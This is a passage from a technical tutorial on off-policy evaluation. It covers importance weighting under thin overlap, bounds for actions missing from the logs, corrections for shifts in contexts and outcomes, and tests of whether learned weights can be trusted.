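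However, the relative ratio is the correct weight for a dataset in which a share α of the items came from the target policy, not for the real log. In the original two-action example with α = 0.5, the relative ratios are 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. Applied to the real log, they give an estimate of 0.32, or 0.5 after self-normalising, when the true value is 0.8. The self-normalised figure is the value of a policy between the two that takes A and B equally often.

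The analyst can convert a relative ratio back into the ordinary weight with *w* = (1 − α)*r*/(1 − α*r*), but the weight is then unstable again. With α = 0.1 and the target centred at 3, a dose of 3 has a weight of 90 and a relative ratio of 9.09. Estimating the ratio as 9.5, an error of less than 5%, raises the weight to 171. For an action missing from the logs, the relative ratio is exactly 1/α, but the logs still contain no outcome to multiply by it. The ratio is more useful for its original purpose of measuring how different two distributions are, which requires no outcomes.

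### Capping the weights as the log grows

Clipping with a fixed limit leaves a bias that more data can't remove. If the limit rises with the size of the log, the bias shrinks. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, worked out how quickly the limit should rise for a long sequence of *T* logged steps. Their truncated doubly robust estimator caps the learned ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. It requires known logging probabilities and a bounded ratio for each single action, but the ratio for states can be unbounded.

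For example, a policy that brings more customers into a queue will sometimes produce queues far longer than any in the logs, and the ratio has no upper limit. Mehrabi and Wager assume only that large ratios are rare:

$$P_\mu(\omega\ge t)\le \frac{C}{t^{\,1+\delta}},$$

where ω is the ratio for a logged state, *C* is a constant, and a larger δ means that extreme ratios are rarer. If δ is above 1, the mean squared ratio is finite.

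A cap at τ causes a bias of roughly τ<sup>−δ</sup>. For δ below 1, the variance is roughly τ<sup>1−δ</sup>/*T*. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance gives a cap of *T*<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup> and the following rates.

| Rarity of extreme ratios | Cap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < δ < 1 | *T*<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup> | *T*<sup>−2δ/(1+δ)</sup> |
| δ = 1 | √*T* | (log *T*)/*T* |
| δ > 1 | √*T* or higher | 1/*T* |

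These rates hold when the learned ratio and the value function are accurate enough. Otherwise the product of their mean squared errors dominates. When δ is above 1, the estimator can also have the lowest possible large-sample variance, given a suitable cap and somewhat stricter conditions.

With δ = 0.5, the mean squared error falls as *T*<sup>−2/3</sup>, so halving the typical error takes eight times as much data instead of four. The error falls more slowly when δ is smaller. Mehrabi and Wager show that if no action ratio exceeds e<sup>ζ</sup>, and the influence of the starting state fades by a factor of e every *t*₀ steps, then δ is at least 1/(ζ*t*₀). With action ratios of up to 4 and *t*₀ = 5, this guarantees only δ = 0.14, and halving the error could take about 240 times as much data. Hu and Wager proved in 2023 that no estimator can achieve a faster rate in general for processes with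 these two properties.

In simulations, capping lowered the error considerably. In one, a chain of 20 states, the target policy reached high states far more often than the logging policy did. The ratio for the last state was about 19 trillion, so the ratio had an upper limit, but one too large to be useful. Capping also helped in a simulated queue where the ratio had no upper limit. But the estimator used the exact ratios in these simulations, so the results don't show how well capping works when the ratios are learned. A smooth learned ratio may never reach the cap in the states where the true ratio would.

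A fast rate also doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a particular log. In the dose example, extreme weights become rare so quickly that every δ qualifies, so the best rate applies at every distance. But the rate leaves out constants, including the mean squared weight of 8,103.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When overlap is missing, an analyst can report the range of values that the logs allow. The policy value has two parts:

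$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\!\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\!\!\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\!\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)=0}\!\!\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

She can estimate the first part by weighting, but the second part involves outcomes nobody observed. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the second part lies between 0 and the probability that the target policy does something the logs don't cover. In the example with action C, that gives a range from 0.5 to 0.8. Economists call the ends of such a range Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

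Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that outcomes change gradually from one context to another. For each action, the average outcome can differ between two contexts by at most *L* times the distance between them:

$$|q(x,a)-q(x',a)|\le L\,d(x,x').$$

Suppose action C has a 60% success rate for logged users aged 50, and the logs contain no older users who received it. If ages are scaled so that 20 years is a distance of 0.2 and *L* is 1, C's success rate at age 70 is between 40% and 80%. If the logs cover several ages, each gives its own limits, and the analyst uses the tightest. Khan and colleagues prove that contexts outside the logs never tighten one another's limits, so the analyst needs only the distances to logged contexts, not a large optimisation.

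This assumption relates contexts but not actions, so if the logging policy never took C for anyone, smoothness across users gives no information about C, and the range stays at 0.5 to 0.8. To narrow it, the analyst would have to assume something about how C resembles A or B. For free text, where almost every response is new, the analyst would need a meaningful measure of distance between responses.

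Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. The site had chosen articles at random, so the bounds could be compared with the true click rates of other policies. They used 10,086 of the visits to simulate a policy that limited users who scored below 0.5 on one characteristic to the half of the articles expected to do well. They then evaluated policies with lower cutoffs, which would show all the articles to some of the users who had seen only that half.

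| Cutoff of the target policy | Share of points without overlap | Reduction in width from assuming *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The reduction is relative to the Manski bounds. At a cutoff of 0.25, those bounds are at most 0.168 wide, so the narrower ones are at most about 0.045 wide. That may still be too wide for a site where click rates are a few per cent, since Khan and colleagues give a minimum of 4.5% as an example of a deployment requirement. At a cutoff of 0.40, the width is at most 0.004. Extrapolating with the outcome model gave a single estimate for each policy, but it was too high.

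Choosing *L* is partly a judgement. The steepest change in the fitted outcomes within the logs gives a minimum for *L*, but outcomes could change faster outside the logs. Khan and colleagues recommend asking how large *L* could be before the decision would change. For the policy with a cutoff of 0.30, the click rate is guaranteed to be at least 4.5% if *L* is no more than 0.5, and the site's staff can consider whether an *L* within that limit is plausible.

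A second experiment shows what happens when *L* is too small. It used the Yeast classification data with the rarest classes removed, and a logging policy that never chose a label with a predicted probability below 5%. The table gives the share of intervals that came within 0.01 of containing the true value.

| Assumed *L* | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
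| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

With *L* at 1 or 2, the fitted outcomes in larger logs changed faster than the assumption allowed. The bounds were then undefined, which the experiment counted as a failure, but the analyst can at least see that her assumption conflicts with the data. The last row assumes only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, which was true, but a quarter of the intervals still missed the true value at 1,000 items. The bounds account for the unknown outcomes but not for sampling error in the part that weighting estimates.

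The intervals could be very narrow when overlap was missing for only a few decisions. In a version of the Yeast test with simplified characteristics and *L* = 1, they averaged 0.0031 wide with 1,000 items and 0.0017 with 3,000. An earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, designed for choosing policies safely, gave widths of 0.0049 and 0.0024.

Accounting for sampling error in the smoothness bounds is difficult. The mean squared error of the estimated bounds falls at best as *n*<sup>−2/(*k*+2)</sup>, with *n* observations and *k* characteristics, so with five characteristics, halving the typical error takes 128 times as much data. Standard confidence intervals don't apply when the error shrinks this slowly. They are available for Manski bounds, and *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (Ben-Michael, 2025) provides them for a wider class of bounds, using a correction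 similar to the doubly robust one. That class requires the assumptions to apply separately in each context, so it excludes smoothness, which links different contexts.

Bounds can also help when overlap is thin, if the analyst treats the rarest actions as missing. In the dose example with the target at 3, she could use known weights for doses up to 2.5 and assume only that the outcomes of higher doses lie between 0 and 1. Her range would be 0.15 to 0.84, and with 1,000 items each end would have a standard deviation of 0.04. The range is wide because 69% of the target policy's doses exceed 2.5, but it reaches the true value of 0.841. With the target at 1, the range would be 0.09 to 0.16.

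## When users, tasks or outcomes change after logging

An estimate can be wrong because the contexts or outcomes have changed since logging, even when the logs cover the target policy's actions well.

### The context ratio and the action ratio

Let *p*₀(*x*) be the distribution of contexts in the log and *p*₁(*x*) their distribution in deployment. If each action still has the same average outcome in each context, the policy value in deployment is

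$$V_1(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[r(x)\,w(x,a)\,y\big],\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)},\quad w(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}.$$

The full weight is the context ratio *r* times the action ratio *w*. Recorded action probabilities give *w* exactly, but they contain no information about *r*, because the system didn't choose its users. So even an analyst who uses classical importance sampling has to learn the context ratio. She needs the logged contexts and a sample of deployment contexts, which doesn't need to include outcomes. She can then fit the ratio by minimising the Riesz loss.

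She could also learn the full weight in one step, by drawing a target action for each new context and comparing the resulting context-action pairs with the logged ones. This is convenient if she doesn't have the logging probabilities. Otherwise, factoring the weight gives her a simpler function to learn, since *r* depends only on the context.

Suppose 90% of the users in the log are regulars and 10% are newcomers, but deployment will have equal numbers of both. B succeeds and A fails for regulars, while the reverse is true for newcomers. As before, the logging policy takes B 20% of the time and the target policy takes it 80% of the time, so the target policy has a value of 0.8 for regulars and 0.2 for newcomers.

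| User and action | Share of the log | Outcome | Action ratio | Context ratio | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, A | 0.72 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Regular, B | 0.18 | 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| Newcomer, A | 0.08 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Newcomer, B | 0.02 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

With the action ratios alone, the estimate is 0.18 × 4 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.74, which is the value for the old mix of users. With the full weights, it is 0.50, the correct value for deployment. For a log of 1,000 items, the first estimate has a standard deviation of 0.048, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.83 and excludes 0.50.

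The mistake also affects the choice between policies. On the old mix, the logging policy has a value of 0.26, so the target policy looks almost three times as good, but in deployment both policies have a value of 0.5.

The correction makes the weights more extreme. The mean squared weight rises from 3.25 to 9.03, and the nominal effective sample size for 1,000 items falls from 308 to 111.

### A doubly robust estimator for new contexts

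Kato and colleagues combine the two ratios with an outcome model. With *n* logged items and *m* new contexts *z*, their estimator is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat r(x_i)\,\hat w(x_i,a_i)\big(y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_a\pi(a\mid z_j)\,\hat q(z_j,a).$$

This is the earlier doubly robust estimator, except that the weights include the context ratio and the second part averages the model's predictions over the new contexts. Either the outcome model or the product of the two ratios has to be right.

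Without context shift, knowing the logging policy is enough to make a doubly robust estimate right in large samples. Kato and colleagues point out that this is no longer enough when contexts shift, because *r* is still unknown. In the example, suppose the outcome model predicts the same number for everyone. The estimate is then 0.74 if the analyst leaves *r* out of the correction, whatever that number is, and 0.50 if she includes it.

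A poorly learned ratio also causes error. With the ridge penalty of 0.1 from earlier sections, the context ratio for newcomers falls from 5 to 2.5, and the purely weighted estimate is 0.41, even though every action probability is exact.

Kato and colleagues also derive the lowest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[r^2w^2\sigma^2\big]+\frac1m\operatorname{Var}\big(v(z)\big),$$

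where σ² is the outcome noise and *v*(*z*) is the target policy's value in context *z*. New contexts are often cheap, but collecting more of them reduces only the second term. If the weights are extreme, the first term usually dominates, and only more logged outcomes will reduce it.

They tested the estimator on three classification datasets, with an outcome of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. They used 800 items from each dataset and logged about 70% of them, with each item's chance of being logged depending on its features. The target policy followed a trained classifier 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The table shows mean squared errors over 20 repetitions for two logging policies, one that followed the classifier 70% of the time and one that always chose at random. The analyst had to estimate both ratios.

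| Dataset and logging policy | Outcome model | Weighting, plug-in context ratio | Weighting, directly fitted context ratio | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatImage, 70% classifier | 0.073 | 67 | 0.045 | 0.107 |
| SatImage, random | 0.372 | 58 | 0.022 | 0.154 |
| Vehicle, 70% classifier | 0.040 | 218,390 | 0.568 | 0.029 |
| Vehicle, random | 0.210 | 173,604 | 0.233 | 0.037 |
| PenDigits, 70% classifier | 0.089 | 1,074 | 0.052 | 0.118 |
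| PenDigits, random | 0.511 | 231 | 0.116 | 0.314 |

The plug-in method estimated the two context densities with kernels and divided them, which worked very poorly with 16 or more features. Fitting the ratio directly, with a kernel version of least-squares importance fitting, worked much better. However, on Vehicle with the 70% classifier log, it still did worse than always guessing 0.5, which has an error of at most 0.25.

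The doubly robust estimator was the steadiest, though weighting with the fitted ratio beat it in four of the six rows. Its errors were also large in absolute terms, since a mean squared error of 0.107 means the estimate was typically off by about 0.33. More data reduced the error only slightly. On SatImage with random logs, it fell from 0.169 with 300 items to 0.145 with 1,000, so most of it was probably bias.

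### Later work on context shift

Guo and colleagues in effect tested whether an estimated context ratio is worth using. Their outcome model moves toward a default prediction where logged data are sparse, and a density ratio controls how far it moves. They compared five families of estimators in 1,260 combinations of dataset, policies and context shift. When the true ratios were known, the full-ratio family was best in 607 combinations and the action-ratio-only family in 372. When classifiers estimated the ratios, the full-ratio family was best in 161 and the action-ratio-only family in 690.

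Guo and colleagues attribute the reversal to context ratios that were hard to estimate and made training unstable. A purely weighted estimate still needs these ratios, because it has no other way to account for a change of users. A good outcome model can handle the change without them by averaging its predictions over the new users.

*Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar doubly robust estimator for choosing who should receive a treatment. It estimates the context ratio with a model that predicts whether a person belongs to the logged or the new population. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) instead learns the weights with Riesz regressions, and its theory covers neural networks and the Lasso. The method can estimate a treatment's long-term effect by combining a short experiment, in which the treatment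 changes people's short-term results, with a separate dataset that links those results to long-term outcomes.

Off-policy evaluation is harder for a hospital that has few records of its own and is about to offer a treatment it has never used. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) adds logs from similar domains, such as other hospitals, countries or groups of users. Its weights divide the target policy's probability by an average of the pooled domains' logging policies, each multiplied by its domain's context ratio. An action that is new in one domain then has a finite weight, provided it has been tried in another domain in the pool.

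Outcomes may differ between the pooled domains too, so the method also uses an outcome model. Natsubori and colleagues prove that the bias is zero if the model's error is the same in every pooled domain. The model can therefore be wrong about how well a treatment works, as long as it is right about how much the treatment's results differ between hospitals. A hospital can't use its own logs to check those differences for a treatment it has never used.

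### Why perfect weights return the old outcomes

Now suppose that the contexts stay the same but the average outcome of an action changes from *q*₀(*x*, *a*) to *q*₁(*x*, *a*) after logging. With exact weights, the estimate averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,y]=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,q_0(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[q_0],$$

while the true value is 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[*q*₁]. The error is 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[*q*₀ − *q*₁]. The weights have dropped out of it, so better weights can't make it smaller.

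A doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, even with a perfect model of the new outcomes. In the earlier case where B's outcome fell from 1 to 0.5, such a model gives the correct value of 0.4. But every logged B has an outcome of 1, so the correction adds 0.2 × 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and returns the estimate to 0.8.

*Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on medical treatment rules, names changing standards of care as a cause of outcome shift. A model from the original trial may then rank patients wrongly even if the new patients look like the old ones. The tutorial recommends retraining or a formal analysis of whether the results transfer. If retraining is impossible, it suggests restricting the policy to patient groups with strong trial evidence.

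### Recent outcomes

The most direct remedy is to use newer outcomes. In principle, the analyst could weight each logged item by how much more likely its combination of context, action and outcome is now than when it was logged. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) learns joint weights of this kind for classifiers, using a small amount of weakly labelled data from after the shift. The method does not require that only the inputs or only the labels changed.

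If action B succeeded 80% of the time in the log and succeeds 50% of the time now, the joint weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a success and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a failure. But with a single context, calculating these weights requires already knowing the new success rate. Joint weights reduce the number of new labels needed only if the change follows a pattern that a model can learn from a few examples.

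A simpler approach is to discard old items, but this makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a log gains 100 items a week, each weighted outcome has a variance of 2, and the policy value falls by 0.01 a week. If an analyst estimates next week's value from only the last week of data, the estimate has a bias of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With a full year of data, the standard deviation falls to 0.02 but the bias rises to 0.27. Using about seven weeks gives the lowest mean squared error, with a bias of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the rate of decline and has to estimate it from the same noisy log.

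### Models of drift over time

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) explains that time can't be treated as another part of the context, with a context ratio to match. The log contains no entries from the future, so the ratio for a future date doesn't exist.

An earlier method, Prognosticator, divides the log into periods, estimates the target policy's value in each, and uses regression to extend the trend into the future. Short periods give noisy estimates, long ones hide changes that happen within them, and the trend may not continue.

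Shimizu and colleagues instead use features of time that recur, such as the day of the week or the season. If φ(*t*) is the feature at time *t*, their estimate for a future time *t*′ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\frac{\mathbf 1\{\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')\}}{p(\phi(t'))}\,w_i\big(y_i-\hat q(x_i,t_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,t',a)\Big],$$

where *p*(φ(*t*′)) is the share of the log with the same feature as *t*′. To predict a Saturday, the correction multiplies the weights of past Saturdays by seven and ignores the other days. The mean squared weight also becomes about seven times as large. The estimate is unbiased if past and future Saturdays have the same outcomes, or if the outcome model correctly predicts how they differ. A steady decline that affects every day equally therefore still causes a bias unless the model captures it.

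The simulation used a log of 1,000 items from one year to predict policy values in the next, with outcomes that depended partly on which of eight seasons they fell in. The method tracked the changing value more closely than Prognosticator or the standard estimators. When the season had little effect, all the methods performed about equally.

They also trained policies on a month of video recommendations from the KuaiRec dataset and evaluated them on the following month. Policies trained with the new method had an average value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for a policy that relied on an outcome model. The evidence for an advantage is weak because the results varied a lot over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.63 for the new method, and the values were off-policy estimates from the second month's data.

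Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity*, avoid importance weights for sequences of decisions. They estimate the probability of each next state given the current state, action and context, then use those probabilities to evaluate each action. The mix of states and contexts in the log may drift in almost any way, but the rule that produces the next state must stay fixed, so the method doesn't handle outcome shift unless the recorded context explains it. The guarantee for the estimated probabilities applies to accuracy at the logged states and actions, so it offers little assurance about rare or missing ones.

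### Worst-case values

If there are no new outcomes and no pattern to extend, the analyst can choose a range of possible changes and report the lowest policy value within it. This is distributionally robust evaluation. Wang and colleagues keep the contexts fixed and let the outcomes in each context move by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ:

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{Q:\,D(Q\|P_x)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[y]\Big],$$

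where *P*<sub>*x*</sub> is the distribution of the target policy's outcomes in context *x* at the time of logging. Searching over every distribution *Q* would be impossible, but for each context the worst case equals

$$\sup_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-y/\alpha}\mid x\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\},$$

which has only one unknown number, α. The exponential makes bad outcomes count for more. The logs contain outcomes of the logging policy, so the analyst still needs action ratios to estimate this average. Wang and colleagues do so with a doubly robust estimator, which has the same trouble with thin overlap as an ordinary one.

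For an action that succeeded 80% of the time in the log, the worst-case success rate is 0.74 at a δ of 0.01, 0.66 at 0.05, 0.60 at 0.1 and 0.52 at 0.2. Even a small δ lowers the rate noticeably, because for small δ the drop is proportional to the square root of δ. The worst-case value of the policies in Wang and colleagues' simulation fell similarly. With 19,500 training items, it was 0.231 at a δ of 0.05 and 0.083 at 0.2. When they shifted the outcomes at random by a divergence of 0.1, the lowest value they found was 0.217, well above the theoretical worst case of 0.168.

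Some earlier methods set a single limit on how far contexts and outcomes can shift together. Wang and colleagues consider this needlessly pessimistic when the analyst can see the new contexts, because the worst case may involve a change in users that she knows hasn't happened.

The Kullback–Leibler range also excludes any distribution with outcomes that never occurred in the log, because the divergence to such a distribution is infinite. If B never failed during logging, its worst-case success rate is therefore 1 for every δ, even if its actual success rate later falls to 0.5. Wang and colleagues' assumptions rule this case out, but it could easily arise with a short log.

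An analyst can't determine δ from the logs, but she can find the δ at which the decision would change. If the current policy's success rate stays at 60%, a new policy with a logged success rate of 80% remains better for any δ below about 0.105. If she has records of outcome changes in earlier years, she can compare them with that threshold. Liu, Yang and colleagues also provide a sensitivity analysis for cases where both contexts and outcomes shift.

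### When deployment changes the users

Sometimes the new policy itself causes the shift. Suppose B is a discount. Customers who see it on 20% of their visits may buy whenever it appears, while those who see it on 80% may learn to wait for a better one. B's average outcome depends on the policy, so the new policy's value is 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[*q*<sub>π</sub>], but weighting the logs gives 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[*q*<sub>μ</sub>]. If B's success rate falls from 1 to 0.7 when it becomes common, the policy's value is 0.56 instead of the estimated 0.8. A model of drift doesn't help, because the change starts only after the new policy is deployed.

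Deployment can also change the contexts. People who find that a new language model handles long programming tasks will start giving it longer ones, which won't appear in prompts collected before the launch.

The analyst can remove part of the problem by treating each user's history as part of the state and weighting whole sequences. This requires logs in which some users happened to receive B as often as they would under the target policy, and such users can be extremely rare, as in the earlier ten-step example. Sequence weights also miss effects that pass between users, such as customers telling one another about the discounts, or competitors matching those discounts.

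Changing the policy in stages makes the error smaller and easier to measure. Suppose B's success rate falls in a straight line from 1 when customers see it on 20% of visits to 0.7 when they see it on 80%. If the service first raises the share of B to 30%, the estimate from the old logs is 0.30 and the true value is 0.285. The service will then see from the new outcomes that B's success rate has fallen to 0.95, if it waits long enough for customers to change their habits.

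## Tests of whether a set of weights can be trusted

Bad weights can give a stable estimate with a narrow confidence interval, as the linear weights did in the dose example, so an analyst has to test the weights themselves. The easiest tests use only the weights, others compare the weighted log with samples from the target policy, and one needs new outcomes.

### Tests that use only the weights

True weights average 1 under the logging policy, so the first test is to average the learned weights over logged items that weren't used for fitting. In the two-action example, the average of the true weights over 1,000 items has a standard deviation of 0.047, so an average outside 0.9 to 1.1 is suspicious. The ridge-penalised weights average 0.71 and clearly fail. The analyst has to run this test before self-normalising.

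The average weight also shows when a log happens to contain none of an important action. In the earlier example where the logging policy takes B once in a thousand times, a log without B contains only As, each with a weight of 0.2, so the average is 0.2 instead of the expected 1. But many sets of wrong weights also average exactly 1. For example, weights of 1.25 for A and 0 for B do so when A makes up 80% of the log.

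Another simple test, which Landesberg and Narayan include in their reports, is to divide the largest weight by the total. In a log with a single B, that item has 80% of the total weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one outcome. In a log with no B, no item has more than 0.1% of the weight, so the weights pass the test even though B is missing. The effective sample size fails in the same way, since it is 1.6 for the log with one B and 1,000 for the log with none.

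Learned weights add a worse problem, which is that a model can raise the effective sample size by making its weights more similar. The table shows the effect of moving the weights in the original example towards 1.

| Weights on A and B | Average weight | Effective share of the log | Estimate (truth 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 4 (true) | 1 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 0.625 and 2.5 | 1 | 64% | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.2 |

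A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate made with exact weights. When the weights are learned, a high effective sample size may only mean that the weight model has smoothed away the differences that mattered. Constant weights, for example, give the highest possible effective sample size but correct nothing. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the importance weights for several language models until the effective sample size exceeded 80% of the log size, yet the weighted estimates still ranked the models no better than chance.

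The tail index measures how quickly extreme weights become rare. If the chance of a weight above *t* falls in proportion to *t*<sup>−α</sup>, the mean squared weight is infinite when α is 2 or less. Hill's method estimates α by dividing each of the largest few weights by the smallest of them, averaging the logarithms of these ratios, and inverting the average. For top weights of 80, 40, 20 and 10, the average is 1.04 and the estimated index is 0.96.

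In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) instead fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its shape parameter *k* corresponds to 1/α, so the variance is infinite when *k* is 0.5 or higher. They consider estimates unreliable when *k* is above about 0.7, or 0.67 for a sample of 1,000.

In the dose example, Hill's index computed from the largest 5% of the true weights in a log is typically about 2.4 when the target is at a distance of 1, 1.2 at 2, and 0.8 at 3. An index below 1 would imply an infinite average weight, but true weights have a finite average, so either the log is too small to show where the tail ends or the weights are wrong. The linear weights at a distance of 3 pass the test with an index of about 5, although the estimate they give is far too low.

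### The Riesz loss on held-out data

The Riesz loss does depend on the true weights, even though the analyst can compute it without knowing them. Its derivation dropped the constant 𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*w*²] from the squared error of a candidate *g*, so

$$R(g)=\text{squared weight error}-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2].$$

The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every candidate and cancels when the analyst compares two of them:

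$$R(g_1)-R(g_2)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(g_1-w)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(g_2-w)^2\big].$$

On fresh data, the candidate with the lower loss therefore has the lower squared error, apart from sampling noise. But the loss alone can't show whether that error is small. A loss of −10 means the weights are perfect if the mean squared true weight is 10. In the dose example at a distance of 3, the mean squared true weight is 8,103, so the same loss means a squared error of 8,093. The candidate with the lowest weight error also may not give the best value estimate.

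The same equation gives a warning about overlap. A squared error can't be negative, so

$$-R(g)\le\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2].$$

The negative of the held-out loss therefore estimates a lower bound on the mean squared true weight, for any candidate weights. The shrunken weights in the two-action example have a loss of −2.89, so the mean squared true weight is at least 2.89, and its actual value is 3.25. Multiplying the shrunken weights by the constant that minimizes the loss raises the bound to 3.24.

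For the linear weights in the dose example, the bound is 10, with a standard error of about 0.5 from 1,000 held-out logged items and 1,000 target actions. This means that exact weights would leave an effective sample size of at most about 10% of the log. The true figure is 0.012%, so the bound is correct but very loose. With unlimited data, adding the squared dose as a feature would raise the bound to 50.5, and adding the cubed dose as well would raise it to 172. Constant weights give an uninformative bound of 1.

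Hines and Miles show that every Bregman loss splits in the same way. For the Kullback–Leibler loss this leads to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log g]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+1\le D(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

so a held-out loss also gives a lower bound on the divergence that determines how large a log has to be under Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule.

Both bounds hold on average, but estimates from a single held-out sample can violate them. Suppose a model gives doses above 5 a weight of a million and all other doses a weight of 1. A held-out log of 1,000 doses almost certainly contains none above 5, but about 2% of the target policy's doses are that high. The estimated bound is about 45,000, more than five times the true mean squared weight. Capping the candidate's weights before the test prevents this. If a kind of item is absent from 1,000 logged rows, the analyst can be 95% confident that the logging policy produces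 it less than 0.3% of the time. With a cap of 10, such items could change the loss by at most 0.3.

### Balance on features left out of the fit

The right weights balance every feature. An unpenalised linear fit automatically balances the features it uses on the fitting data, so only features left out of the fit provide a test.

Suppose the weights are fitted only to response length, and logged responses average 100 tokens while the target model's average 150. Suppose also that 10% of logged responses contain computer code, regardless of length, compared with 30% of the target model's. Weighting by length then leaves the logged share with code at 10%. With 1,000 responses from each model, the gap of 20 percentage points from the target model's share is about ten standard errors. If raters score responses with code 0.3 higher, the estimate is too low by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

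Functions of a balanced feature, such as its square, can also reveal an error. If the lengths are symmetric around their mean and both models have a standard deviation of 50, the weighted average of squared length is 22,500, while the target's is 25,000. Since 22,500 is the square of the weighted mean length, 150, the weighted log has zero variance in length. The negative weights on short responses cause this impossible result.

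The most useful feature to check is often the outcome model's own prediction, because an imbalance in *q̂* biases the weighted estimate by the same amount. The doubly robust estimator subtracts this imbalance:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{weighted}}-\big(\text{weighted average of }\hat q-\text{target average of }\hat q\big).$$

In the earlier example with shrunken weights, the imbalance was −0.242, which is why the estimate rose from 0.533 to 0.776.

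Balance checks don't use outcomes, so an analyst can run hundreds of them, as long as she allows for the few that will fail by chance. They don't measure balance on features she didn't think to check.

### A classifier as a balance check

An analyst can use a classifier to check for imbalance without listing the features to compare. The analyst gives each logged row its learned weight and each target row a weight of 1, scales the two groups to the same total, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the weights are right, the groups have the same distribution, and no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on fresh rows.

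With constant weights in the two-action example, B makes up 20% of the logged group and 80% of the target group, so guessing "target" for every B is right 80% of the time. After self-normalising, the shrunken weights give B a share of 75%, and the best accuracy is 52.5%. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are non-negative and average 1, the bias of the weighted estimate satisfies

$$|\text{bias}|\le 2\times\text{best possible accuracy}-1.$$

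Here the limit is 0.05, which equals the actual error. But the formula requires the best possible classifier, and the analyst has only the one she trained. Good accuracy proves that the weights are wrong, while poor accuracy may mean only that the classifier is weak. The classifier should at least be a different kind of model from the one that produced the weights, because a model of the same kind may miss the same patterns.

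This test also reveals missing overlap that self-normalising has hidden. In the earlier example, the target policy takes a new action C 30% of the time. Every row with C must be a target row, so accuracy can reach 65%.

A classifier's odds estimate a density ratio, so they can also be used to correct the weights by multiplication. For the shrunken and self-normalised weights, the odds for B are 0.8/0.75 = 1.07, which changes the weight from 3.75 to 4. The corrected weights need a new test on other data. Both the test and the correction work poorly when a few logged rows have most of the weight, because there is then very little logged data to compare with the target rows.

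### Coverage of the target policy's typical behaviour

Landesberg and Narayan propose a test called target-typicality coverage, which doesn't use the learned weights, so smoothing the weights can't improve the result. Coverage is the share of logged responses that are typical of the target model. To decide whether a response is typical, they compute its average surprisal, which is its negative log-probability under the target model divided by its number of tokens. The response counts as typical if its average surprisal is no higher than the 90th percentile among the target model's own responses. They advise against relying on logged data when coverage is below 70%.

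They justify the measure with a lower bound on the standard error. Let *T* be the typical region, which contains a share *P*<sub>π</sub>(*T*) = 0.9 of the target's responses and a share *P*<sub>μ</sub>(*T*) of the logged ones. Inside *T*, the weight is *P*<sub>π</sub>(*T*)/*P*<sub>μ</sub>(*T*) times the ratio of the two distributions within the region. Squaring it and averaging over the log gives

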